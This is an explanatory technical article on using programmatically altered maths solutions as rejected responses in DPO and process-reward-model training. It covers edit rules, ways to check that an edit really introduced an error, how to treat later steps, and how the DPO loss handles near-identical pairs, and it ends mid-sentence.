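# Programmatically altered maths solutions as rejected responses in preference and reward-model training

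## What is an altered maths solution, and why would a model be trained on one?

An altered maths solution is a correct written answer to a maths problem in which a program has changed something, such as a number or an operator, to make it wrong. Researchers use these solutions to train language models, with the correct original as an example of what to write and the altered copy as an example of what to avoid.

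Suppose a shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens and 5 boxes of 6 pencils, and customers then bring back 40 items. Finding how many items stay sold takes four steps:

1. 12 × 8 = 96
2. 5 × 6 = 30
3. 96 + 30 = 126
4. 126 − 40 = 86

A program can then change 96 to 98 in step 1, producing a second solution that differs from the original by one digit. If the original is right, the copy must be wrong, so the program can label the original as better and the copy as worse for training, without a person or another model reading them.

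The four steps and the final answer together are a worked solution. The change the program applies, here "replace a digit in a result", is an edit rule. The 98 is a planted error, a mistake put into a correct solution on purpose, either by an edit rule or by a model told to make one. A natural error is a mistake a model makes by itself while solving a problem. The steps after the altered one are the continuation, and whoever writes the edit rule has to decide what to do with them. If they stay as they were, the altered solution still adds 96 and 30 and ends on the right answer, 86. If the program carries the 98 forward, the solution ends on 88.

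Either way, step 1 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. Much of the research looks only at that step because, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, it can be ambiguous what "correct" means for a step after the first error. For example, 96 + 30 = 126 is true, but it does not follow if the solution has just given the number of pens as 98.

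### Where the worked solutions come from

Three public collections of maths problems recur in this research, and GSM8K is the simplest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid people to write about 8,500 grade-school word problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the writers explained their work in their own words. One of the printed examples, about a baker's 8 dozen cookies, uses the same calculation as the first line of the pen problem, 12 × 8 = 96.

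MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced this set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, which covers seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each problem has a full solution with the final answer in a marked box, so a program can check it. Much of the work in these solutions is choosing a method, and a rule that changes digits cannot change the method.

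*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) introduced AQuA, a dataset of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written rationale. Roughly a third are practice questions for exams such as the GMAT and GRE. Crowd workers wrote the rest, modelling each on one of those questions. Cobbe and colleagues complain that many of the problems follow templates and that the written solutions had poor quality control. Errors in the solutions are a problem for anyone who alters them to make rejected responses, because the unaltered solution serves as the preferred response and may itself be wrong.

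### What training does with a good and a bad example

The ordinary way to improve a model on such problems is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further on prompts paired with good answers so that those answers become more probable. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) split the solutions into examples where the prompt is the problem plus the steps so far and the answer is the next step. They got 34,197 examples from 7,473 GSM8K training problems.

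Fine-tuning of this kind uses no examples of bad answers, and some researchers think this does harm. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which undesirable outputs became more likely along with the preferred ones. They suggest this may be why gains from fine-tuning level off in mathematics, and argue for a method that makes bad outputs less likely.

Such a method needs preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, with the better labelled "chosen" and the worse "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It measures both against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and a setting in the formula controls how far the trained model may drift from that copy. DPO receives only the pair and its labels, and has no component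 that checks the mathematics.

The rejected text also has to contain errors a model can learn from. Lahlou and colleagues point out that a random string of characters would be an invalid step too, but a model would learn nothing from avoiding it. They would ideally use steps that are almost correct, or that contain errors a person or a language model could be expected to make.

Altered solutions are also used to train reward models. A reward model scores solutions, and developers use the scores to pick the best of many attempts or to steer further training. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution and is usually trained on whether final answers were right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) favour scoring by step because it locates the mistake, and because a check of final answers lets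 through solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. For example, the altered pen solution with its continuation left alone would pass such a check because it ends on 86. The researchers used each kind of reward model to choose among many attempts at 500 MATH problems. The PRM did clearly better, and 78.2% of the attempts it chose were correct.

Training a PRM requires labels that mark which steps are correct. An altered solution provides these labels without separate annotation, because the steps before the edit are correct and the edited step is wrong.

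### The alternatives to editing

Editing is one of several ways to get a labelled wrong step. Human annotation and Monte Carlo estimation only label the steps of solutions that a model has already written. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that nearly all earlier training data for PRMs was made by labelling existing solutions in this way.

| Source | Main cost | Where the error lies | Likeness to natural errors |
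|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own wrong answers | Reading each answer to find the mistake | Unknown until a person or strong model finds it | Complete |
| A weaker model's answers | Running the weaker model | Assumed, and there may be no error | Natural, but another model's |
| Human labels on model solutions | Skilled labour | Marked by a reader | Complete |
| Monte Carlo labels on model solutions | Many completions for every step | Estimated, with noise | Complete |
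| Edits | Close to nothing | Known in advance, if the original is correct | In doubt |

The model's own wrong answers are the most natural source of rejected responses. Lai and colleagues had a model solve problems with known answers and kept the solutions that ended on a wrong one. A person or GPT-4 then read each solution up to its first error, which became the rejected step. The researchers rejected only that step because a wrong solution usually starts well, and rejecting all of it would also penalise the correct steps. For the chosen step, they restarted the model just before the error and took the next step from an attempt that reached the right answer. This produced about 10,000 pairs. Filtering on final answers misses faulty solutions that happen to end correctly.

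Asking a weaker model for the rejected response takes less work, but nobody has checked that its answer is wrong. Lahlou and colleagues give an example in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The correct next step gives 24 for May, and so does the small model's response, which the dataset marks as rejected. Training on that pair teaches at most a preference for one wording over another. The researchers recognised this risk and also changed the digits in the weaker model's answers.

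Human labels come closest to certainty. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The team chose to show them wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly, because labels on those would be the most informative. Human labelling was expensive even for OpenAI, where the work took place, so the researchers used their large PRM in place of human labellers for several of their comparisons.

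Monte Carlo labels replace the reader with repetition. To judge a step, a program has a model complete the solution from that point many times and counts how often the final answer comes out right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) has the estimate as a simple ratio:

$$c_t = \frac{\text{correct completions from step } t}{\text{all completions from step } t}$$

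Suppose eight completions continue the pen solution after "12 × 8 = 98". If they all carry the 98 forward, they end on 88, the ratio is 0 and the step counts as wrong. If one of them recalculates and reaches 86, the false step would count as good under the rule in *Math-Shepherd*, where Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used eight completions per step and trained their PRM to treat a single success as enough. This happens because they set out to measure a step's potential to lead to the right answer, and they accept that this definition brings in some noise.

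A correct step can be labelled wrong because the completing model is too weak to finish the problem, and a wrong step can be labelled correct because the model goes on to fix the mistake, as *Beyond the First Error* (2025) explains. *SCAN* (2025) traces these labelling errors mainly to the limits of the completing model, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that the labels depend heavily on which model does the sampling and how.

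Testing steps by sampling completions also takes a lot of computation. For the comparison in *Beyond the First Error*, generating eight completions for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly 83 seconds of chip time per step. A search that first tests a step near the middle of the solution, and then continues only in the half where the first error must lie, saves some of that time.

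How much label quality matters depends on the test. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding the first error in solutions by various models, although it had the least training data, and one trained on Monte Carlo labels was the worst. When the PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed. A PRM can therefore be good at choosing the best solution but poor at finding where a solution went wrong, so it matters which ability was tested in any experiment with altered solutions.

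### The appeal of edits, and the doubt

By comparison, an edit rule looks attractive because it needs no labeller or GPU. It can turn one correct step into as many wrong ones as needed, and it records exactly where it made each change.

The errors in altered solutions may not resemble those a model would naturally make. For the step in which Natalia sells 48/2 = 24 clips in May, the digit-changing program of Lahlou and colleagues produced 32/4 = 19. The problem contains no 32 and no reason to divide by 4, and 32/4 is not 19. A competent model seems unlikely to write that line, so training a model to avoid it may teach it to avoid an error it would never have made. Changing 96 to 98 produces a more realistic error. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues found that their models frequently got calculations wrong, and gave them a calculator for that reason. But they also found that larger models made fewer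 such mistakes, and if that trend holds, arithmetic slips will become less typical of models' natural errors as models improve. Other errors, such as misreading the question or choosing the wrong method, are harder to imitate with a rule that edits characters.

There is some indirect evidence that the origin of the text matters. Lai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of pairs. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.8% when the chosen steps came from the model itself, but only to 55.1% when GPT-4 had written the corrections. The gap is small, about 35 problems in a test of 5,000, and it concerns the chosen step, whereas the worry about edits is mostly about the rejected one. But edited pairs usually take their chosen steps from a textbook-style solution, so neither half is in the model's own words.

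The larger worry is that a model may learn to spot the altered solution in a pair without checking the mathematics. In the pen example, it could multiply 12 by 8, but it could also notice that step 1 ends in 98 while step 3 begins with 96. That comparison takes no multiplication and works only because the program left the later steps unchanged. The model might also learn that 98 is unlikely to appear after "12 × 8 =". A feature that reveals an edit without any check of the mathematics is an edit cue. On the training pairs, a model that relies on a cue can score as well as one that does the multiplication.

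Researchers saw a milder form of this problem before they began training models on altered solutions. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small model could rank a much larger model's solutions surprisingly well, but suspected that the small model often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of thorough verification. Those solutions contained many kinds of natural errors. Because planted errors all come from the same few rules, a shortcut for spotting them could be easier to find and more reliable during training.

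Training on altered solutions could teach a model to check arithmetic and logic, or only to recognise the marks that an edit leaves. Testing it on other solutions can help show which it has learned. A model that has learned to check should still catch natural errors, which no program introduced. Its judgement should also stay the same after a label-preserving edit, which changes the text but not its correctness, such as writing 8 × 12 = 96 for 12 × 8 = 96. A model that has learned only to recognise edits may miss the natural errors and penalise the harmless edits.

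## How does a program turn a correct step into a wrong one, and is the result always wrong?

Most edit rules work on equations. The program searches a step for a number, an operator, a second number, an equals sign and a result, changes one of these parts, and puts the new equation where the old one stood. In outline:

```
alter(step, rule, recompute):
    equations = every piece of the step of the form  a op b = c
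    if there are none: return nothing
    pick one equation (a, op, b, c) at random
    (a2, op2, b2, c2) = rule(a, op, b, c)
    if recompute: c2 = value of (a2 op2 b2)
    if nothing has changed: return nothing
    arithmetic_holds = (value of (a2 op2 b2) equals c2)
    return the step with the new equation, and arithmetic_holds
```

The recompute setting determines what kind of fault an edit produces. Suppose a rule changes × to + in step 1 of the pen problem, 12 × 8 = 96. With recomputation off, the program writes 12 + 8 = 96, which is false arithmetic that anyone can catch with a calculator, without reading the problem. With recomputation on, it writes 12 + 8 = 20, which is true but doesn't fit the problem, because adding the number of boxes to the number of pens in a box doesn't count anything. Rules that delete or move whole steps can leave a gap in the reasoning even when every remaining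 equation is true and fits the problem, and some edits introduce no fault at all.

A program can easily find the equations in GSM8K because the written solutions mark each calculation with double angle brackets so that a calculator can process it. The result appears twice, once inside the brackets and once after them, so the program has to change both copies. A solution that reads "a dozen boxes of eight makes 96 pens" has no equation of the expected form, so the program skips it.

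### Changing a number

The safest rule replaces only the computed result in an equation, such as changing 96 to 98. If the new number has a different value, the equation must be false. The rule fails only in small ways: the program may draw the same number again, write the same value differently (96.0), or change a rounded result to another acceptable rounding, such as 3.3 instead of 3.33 for 10 ÷ 3.

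A program can choose the false number in many ways. For *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four-digit multiplication, read their mistakes, and wrote six rules to imitate them. The examples below apply five of the rules to step 3, 96 + 30 = 126.

| Rule | Example | Share of errors in addition steps | Share in other steps |
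|---|---|---|---|
| Add or omit a carry | See below | 50% | 0% |
| Add a random whole number from −10 to 10 | 133 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Add a random whole number from −100 to 100 | 68 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Replace one digit with a different digit | 176 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with a different digit no more than 2 away | 146 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace two neighbouring digits with random ones | 153 | 20% | 40% |

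The carry rule looks for a column whose digits, including any carry, sum to 9 or 10, and treats the 9 as a 10 or the 10 as a 9. It can't be applied to 96 + 30, where the columns sum to 6 and 12. In 9,872 + 86,380 the leftmost column sums to 9, and changing that to 10 turns the correct 96,252 into 106,252. Three of the other rules can produce the right answer by accident. For example, a random whole number from −10 to 10 is 0 once in 21 draws on average, which leaves the answer unchanged. Wu and colleagues had the correct step, so comparing the altered step with it is enough to catch these cases.

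A second rule replaces an input number. Changing the 8 in step 1 to 9 gives 12 × 9 = 96, which is false. If the program then recomputes the result, it gets 12 × 9 = 108, which is true but uses a 9 that appears nowhere in the problem. A program can also imitate a copying slip by reversing digits, which gives 21 × 8 = 168. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) includes such copying errors, for example 54 for 45, in a test set of handwritten school maths.

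The replacement is harder to spot when it comes from the problem itself. In 12 × 6 = 72, both numbers come from the pen problem and the arithmetic is right, but the solution multiplies the number of boxes of pens by the number of pencils in a box. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) make edits like this for maths and science problems by swapping one quantity for another with the same unit and data type, such as the initial velocity for the final velocity. A program then recomputes the result.

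Random digit replacement changes both inputs and results. Lahlou and colleagues replace every digit in a step, and nothing else, with one drawn from 0 to 9, so 12 × 8 = 96 might become 47 × 3 = 10. They leave out steps that contain no digits. They redraw until the new text differs from the original, but they don't check whether the new equation is false.

For the first line of the pen problem, the risk is small. There are 100,000 ways to fill its five digit positions, and 386 of them make a true equation if leading zeros are allowed. Excluding the original, about one altered copy in 260 is therefore true. Nearly all of these, such as 14 × 7 = 98, are still wrong for the pen problem, but one is 05 × 6 = 30, the solution's own second step with a leading zero.

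### Changing an operator or a term

An operator rule replaces the sign in a step with a different one from a list, then either keeps the old result or recomputes it. In step 4, changing − to + and recomputing gives 126 + 40 = 166. A solver who misread the returned items as extra sales would make the same mistake. The altered step is still correct when both operators give the same result, as with 2 × 2 and 2 + 2, adding or subtracting 0, and multiplying or dividing by 1.

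In science problems, the same idea extends to whole formulas. In an example from Zi and colleagues, the question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s. The correct step is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 joules. The altered step calculates momentum instead, 2 × 3 = 6 kg·m/s. Its arithmetic and units are right, but the researchers label it wrong because it applies the wrong principle.

That label is correct if the solution stops there and gives 6 as the answer. But momentum can also be an intermediate step in finding kinetic energy, since squaring 6 and dividing by twice the mass gives 36 ÷ 4 = 9. So whether a true equation counts as an error depends on what the solution does next.

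To drop a term, the program needs a longer expression, such as the pen problem written on one line as 12 × 8 + 5 × 6 − 40 = 86. It splits the left side at the plus and minus signs and removes one piece. If it removes the 40 and keeps the result, it writes 12 × 8 + 5 × 6 = 86, which is false. If it recomputes the result, it writes 12 × 8 + 5 × 6 = 126, which steps 1 to 3 of the original solution establish. This line is wrong only if the words around it present 126 as the final answer. A program that ignores those words could therefore label a correct intermediate step as an error.

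Swapping two terms is the least reliable of these rules. The program exchanges the numbers on either side of an operator, which doesn't change the result of an addition or multiplication, since 30 + 96 equals 96 + 30 and 8 × 12 equals 12 × 8. It usually does change the result of a subtraction or division. Step 4 becomes 40 − 126 = 86, which is false, or 40 − 126 = −86, which is true but makes no sense as a number of items.

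Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, had a language model edit its own correct steps by replacing, swapping or deleting a few words or symbols. They reason that mathematics is so sensitive to error that changing any number or symbol breaks the procedure. Swapping the terms of an addition is a counterexample, because the sum stays the same. A language model told to introduce an error will probably avoid such a swap, but a program that picks terms at random won't.

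Shuffling carries the same risk. *ROSCOE* (2022), which introduces automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, lists twelve edit rules, one of which randomly rearranges all the operators in a solution. The pen solution has two multiplications, one addition and one subtraction, which can be arranged in 12 distinct orders. A random shuffle therefore leaves the solution unchanged one time in 12, unless the program checks that the order is different.

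### Deleting and reordering steps

To delete a step, a program only has to choose one and remove it. Without step 2, the pen solution reads:

1. 12 × 8 = 96
2. 96 + 30 = 126
3. 126 − 40 = 86

Deleting the step that computes 30 leaves every remaining line true, and a reader can work out the 30 from the 5 boxes of 6 pencils in the problem. Deleting the last step does more damage, because the solution then ends on 126, which is only an intermediate result.

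Researchers differ on whether a solution with a missing step is wrong. *ROSCOE* labels every solution altered by a rule as faulty, whatever the effect. This includes solutions with a removed or repeated step, so one that works out 5 × 6 = 30 twice gets the same label as one with a wrong number in it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, count a missing step as an error only if the step was necessary. Nath and colleagues class their 81 solutions that skip a non-essential step as correct.

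Missing steps are also hard to detect. *ROSCOE*'s reference-free scores did not consistently detect removed steps across its datasets. When Li and colleagues asked language models to name the type of error in a solution, missing steps were the hardest type to identify.

A reordering rule can also leave a solution correct, because some steps don't depend on each other. In the pen solution, steps 1 and 2 can change places, but step 3 needs both of their results, and step 4 needs the result of step 3. Of the 24 possible orders, two satisfy these dependencies, the original and the one that starts with the pencils. If a program shuffles all four steps at random and discards only the original order, one result in 23 is still a correct solution. If it swaps two neighbouring steps, as one of the *ROSCOE* rules does, the share rises to one in three.

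A program can avoid this by recording which step produces each number and which steps use it, then moving a step ahead of another only when it depends on that other step. The result is still a weaker error than false arithmetic. If step 3 comes first, the solution adds 96 and 30 before working out either number, but every equation is true and the answer is still 86. Nath and colleagues count steps out of logical order as a presentation error, and 101 of their altered solutions have this fault.

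### Choosing which mistakes to imitate

Many edit rules are based on lists of observed mistakes, which differ depending on whose mistakes the researchers studied. Xu and colleagues studied solutions by language models and found that, for one 7-billion-parameter model, about 75% of errors lay inside a step that looked sensible. They built their edits around three frequent types of error (wrong calculations, wrong substitutions and omitted terms) and two rarer ones (the wrong order of calculation and the wrong symbol). Nath and colleagues started from the mistakes of pupils in grades 7 to 12, so their list also includes wrong units, misplaced brackets and misused formulas.

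Li and colleagues gathered nine types of error from earlier studies and practical examples: calculation, counting, values that do not match the problem, invented information, unit conversion, operators, confused formulas, missing steps and contradictory steps. A short program can produce five of these in the pen solution. It can change a result, take a number from the wrong item, change a sign, remove a line, or make step 3 use 98 when step 1 gave 96. Inventing information is harder because the writer must understand the story. The problem has no units to convert and no formula to confuse. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 make the edits, with separate instructions for each type, and asked for one error in one step.

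The share of natural errors that a simple rule can imitate depends on the model and on how people classify its errors. For *ROSCOE*, expert annotators marked faults in 200 GSM8K solutions written by a large language model. They found missing steps in 81 of them, commonsense errors in 58, incoherent logic in 57 and details that contradicted the problem in 56. Only 7 contained a false calculation, so a rule that only changes results would imitate one of the rarest faults in this sample.

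This is hard to reconcile with the 75% that Xu and colleagues report, though their figure also includes wrong substitutions and omitted terms, and it comes from a different model. The other scheme might well count an omitted term as a missing step. The two sets of figures give reason to doubt that a list of errors taken from one model applies to another, and they don't show which errors are typical of models in general.

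### Edits that leave the solution correct

When a language model makes the edits, someone has to check them. Nath and colleagues took 609 problems with correct solutions and gave GPT-4o instructions and three examples for making a specific kind of change to each solution. It usually did as they asked, but sometimes it made a different change, altered something irrelevant, or described an error correctly and then left the answer unchanged. The researchers therefore read every altered solution and classified each change as a true error or a superficial one.

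Of the 2,244 solutions in the finished set, 340 have only superficial changes: 159 contain irrelevant information, 100 use a different variable name (f(t) = t² instead of f(x) = x²), and 81 skip a step that the reader does not need. The researchers planned these changes to test whether a model raises false alarms, so 340 is not the number of times GPT-4o failed to introduce an error. Removing a step can cause an error or be only a superficial change, and telling which requires reading the solution.

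Some of the true errors in the set are not mathematical. An answer in fractions where the question asked for decimals counts as an error, and so does switching between "vector" and "line". Someone who wants to train a model to check arithmetic and logic might leave these out.

A program can deliberately change a step in algebra without making it wrong. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes a test of whether models accept unusual but valid solutions to equations. The test uses six families of changes, four of which never affect the equation's solution: adding the same term to both sides, moving a term to the right-hand side, and multiplying or dividing both sides by a nonzero constant. For example, doubling both sides of 3x + 5 = 20 gives 6x + 10 = 40, and x is still 5.

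The remaining two families, multiplying both sides by an expression that contains x and squaring both sides, can introduce false solutions. Multiplying 3x + 5 = 20 by x gives 3x² + 5x = 20x, which both 5 and 0 satisfy. The altered solution is correct only because it then checks both values in the original equation and rejects 0, which gives 5 = 20. A program that deleted this check would make the solution invalid without changing any number in the algebra.

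### Checking that an edit has made an error

The weakest check compares texts. Lahlou and colleagues confirm that the altered step differs from the original, which is enough when the edit changes only a computed result. Xu and colleagues count the character changes needed to turn one step into the other and keep pairs that fall below a set limit. This keeps the edits small but does not show that they are wrong. Their formula as printed has no lower limit, so even an unchanged copy would pass.

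Re-executing the arithmetic proves an error when the equation is false, but a true equation doesn't prove the step right. Both 12 × 6 = 72 and 8 × 12 = 96 are true, and only the first is wrong for the pen problem. Zi and colleagues use calculation for the opposite purpose, to make altered steps whose arithmetic is correct. A program computes the new result, which guarantees that the step will pass their checks of format, value and units, but not that it is wrong for the problem. To make the step wrong, they rely on GPT-5.2, which proposes the swap after reading the problem and the earlier steps.

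Re-execution can also reject ordinary rounding. Zi and colleagues accept a relative difference below one in 100,000, so a textbook solution that gives 10 ÷ 3 as 3.33 would fail. Their checker could not evaluate 38.5% of the operations in a set of geometry problems from MATH, compared with 4.2% in algebra and calculus.

Another check is to carry the altered value through to the end and compare final answers. If the original is correct and the altered solution reaches a different answer, the altered solution must contain an error. A matching answer doesn't show that the altered solution is correct. If the question were only whether the shop sold more pens than pencils, a solution that gives 98 pens and 30 pencils would answer correctly even with a wrong count.

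The strictest check discards an edit if the new step still follows from the problem and the steps before it. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use a symbolic prover to apply this check to logic problems, and use separate checks for faults of order or direction. In a word problem, the check must also account for what each number means. For example, the numbers in the pen problem can be combined to give 98, since 12 × 8 + 8 − 6 = 98, but it doesn't follow that the shop sold 98 pens.

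The table shows the results of the four checks on some of the edits above. Where an edit changed a value, the later steps were recomputed. "Yes" means the check reports a difference or an error.

| Edit | Text differs | Arithmetic is false | Final answer differs | Step does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 98 pens | Yes | Yes | Yes (88) | Yes |
| 12 × 6 = 72 pens | Yes | No | Yes (62) | Yes |
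| 12 × 8 = 98 pens, question asks only whether pens outsold pencils | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 × 12 = 96 pens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Step 2 deleted | Yes | No | No | No |

The verdict on the last row depends on how strict the checker is. The 30 follows from the problem if the checker may fill in the multiplication, but a checker that allows only one operation per line would report a gap.

These checks all depend on the original solution being right. Xu and colleagues take solutions with correct final answers and edit their steps without further filtering, reasoning that most of the steps are accurate. Zi and colleagues also start with correct final answers, but have GPT-5.2 inspect each step because two mistakes can cancel out.

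Li and colleagues had three human evaluators check 180 of their 1,800 altered solutions, and 92.5% met the requirements given to GPT-4. The other 7.5% may still contain errors, since a solution with the wrong type of error would also have failed.

### What to do with the steps that follow

Once a program has changed 96 to 98 in step 1, there are three ways to handle the rest of the solution.

The program can cut the solution off at the altered step. Lahlou and colleagues do this by pairing two versions of a single next step. This avoids the question of how to label later steps, but the pair has no final answer to check and doesn't show the model how an error affects the rest of a solution.

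It can also leave the later steps untouched or recompute them from the false value. In both cases step 2, 5 × 6 = 30, is still correct, because it does not use the number of pens. The labels for steps 3 and 4 depend on what "correct" means:

| Continuation | Step | Is the arithmetic true? | Does it follow from the steps before it? | Is it true of the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 96 + 30 = 126 | Yes | No | Yes |
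| Untouched | 126 − 40 = 86 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputed | 98 + 30 = 128 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recomputed | 128 − 40 = 88 | Yes | Yes | No |

When the later steps are left unchanged, one edit creates both a false product and a contradiction between steps 1 and 3. Nath and colleagues have 80 solutions in which later steps correct an earlier error, and they still label these as errors. Wu and colleagues remove the contradiction by inserting, after the false step, an admission of the mistake and then the correct step, so the rest of the solution follows again.

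When the program recomputes the later steps from the altered one, the altered step contains the only new mistake, and the wrong final answer is consistent with labelling that step wrong. The later steps follow from what precedes them, but they rely on the incorrect figure of 98 pens sold. A developer training a model to judge whether each step follows would mark them correct, while one who wants every number to be right would mark them wrong.

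Recomputing takes more work than replacing 96 with 98. If the customers had brought back 30 items, the pen solution would contain two unrelated 30s, one for the pencils and one for the returns. A program that changed the number of pencils by replacing every later 30 would also change the number of returns. To tell the two apart, the program needs a record of where each number came from. The structured solutions of Zi and colleagues record this, because each step lists its operation and points to the earlier values it uses.

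Some solutions can't be continued from the altered step. For example, x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3. If a program changes the 6 to 7, the equation has no real solutions, so the program has no real values to put in the line "so x = 2 or x = 3". For competition problems like those in MATH, cutting the solution off at the altered step may be the only one of the three treatments that a simple program can carry out without creating a contradiction.

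## What does preference training do with two almost identical solutions?

When the two solutions in a preference pair differ in a single number, what the model learns depends on how the training formula treats the text they share.

### The loss

A loss is a number that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. For one preference pair its loss is

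$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the problem, y⁺ the chosen solution and y⁻ the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training writes a given solution, and π_ref is the same probability for the reference model. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural. The quantity in square brackets is the margin. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss falls as the margin grows. With a larger β, a smaller margin is enough to reach a given loss, so the model can stay closer to the reference.

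Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, retrace the derivation. They start from a reward r for each response and assume that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). The ideal model maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the reference. Its probabilities are π_ref · e^(r/β) / Z, where Z depends only on the problem. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, and the Z term cancels in the difference between two rewards, which leaves the loss above.

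Human judges disagree, so a finite margin may fit their votes best. An edit program always labels the original as better, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, though more and more slowly.

### One changed number, token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a number. The probability of a whole solution is the product of each token's probability given everything before it, so the solution's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

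Take the pen solution with 96 changed to 98 in step 1 and the later steps left alone. Let c stand for the problem followed by "12 × 8 =", and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the tokens after the altered number. Write D(t | context) for the change in a token's log-probability since the start of training. If each number is one token, the margin is

$$\big[D(96\mid c)-D(98\mid c)\big]+\sum_j\big[D(u_j\mid c,96,u_{<j})-D(u_j\mid c,98,u_{<j})\big]$$

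The text "12 × 8 =" has dropped out. Its tokens have the same context in both solutions, hence the same probability, and they cancel exactly. (If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the 9 cancels too, and the solutions part at the 6 and the 8.)

The first bracket contrasts the probability of the right number, 96, with that of the wrong number, 98, after identical text. Raising the probability of 96 or lowering that of 98 widens the gap.

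The sum compares how likely the same later text is after the right number and after the wrong one. This second contrast has nothing to do with the product. Step 3 begins with 96. A model might give that token probability 0.95 after a step 1 that ends in 96, but only 0.10 after one that ends in 98, because it would usually carry the 98 forward. If training only lowers the 0.10 to 0.01, the margin becomes log 10, or 2.30, and with β = 0.2 the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.49. The model has then learned to use the clash between a later 96 and an earlier 98 as an edit cue, but it is no more likely than before to write 96 after "12 × 8 =".

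Recomputing the steps after the error creates a different problem. The rejected solution then contains 98 + 30 = 128, and training lowers the probability of writing 128 after "98 + 30 =", although the sum is right. Lai and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of harm by not rejecting whole answers. Here it affects correct steps after the error, because the earlier steps are identical in both solutions and cancel out.

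### How the right number can become less likely

The margin is a difference, so it can grow while both solutions lose probability. The altered number alone is enough to show this. Suppose the reference model writes 96 with probability 0.70 and 98 with probability 0.05. During training the first falls to 0.60 and the second to 0.005. With β = 0.2,

$$0.2\left[\log\frac{0.60}{0.70}-\log\frac{0.005}{0.05}\right]=0.2\,[-0.154+2.303]=0.430$$

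and −log σ(0.430) = 0.501. The table sets this beside other things training could have done.

| Outcome | Probability of 96 | Probability of 98 | All other tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 96 rises as far as it can, 98 stays | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.663 |
| Both fall | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.395 | 0.501 |
| 96 rises, 98 falls | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.479 |

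When both probabilities fall, the model writes something other than 96 four times in ten, up from three in ten. Yet the loss is far lower than in the second row, where 98 is the only mistake the model can still make, and only 0.022 higher than in the last row, which is the outcome a developer would hope for.

The imbalance comes from the logarithm, because a small change in a probability of 0.05 moves its logarithm 14 times as much as the same change in a probability of 0.70. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero reached the lowest loss whatever happened to the chosen response's probability.

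All this concerns what the loss permits. Whether training actually takes that route depends on how the model's parameters tie the two solutions together. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of one small training step:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\right),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-)\approx C\left(g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2\right)$$

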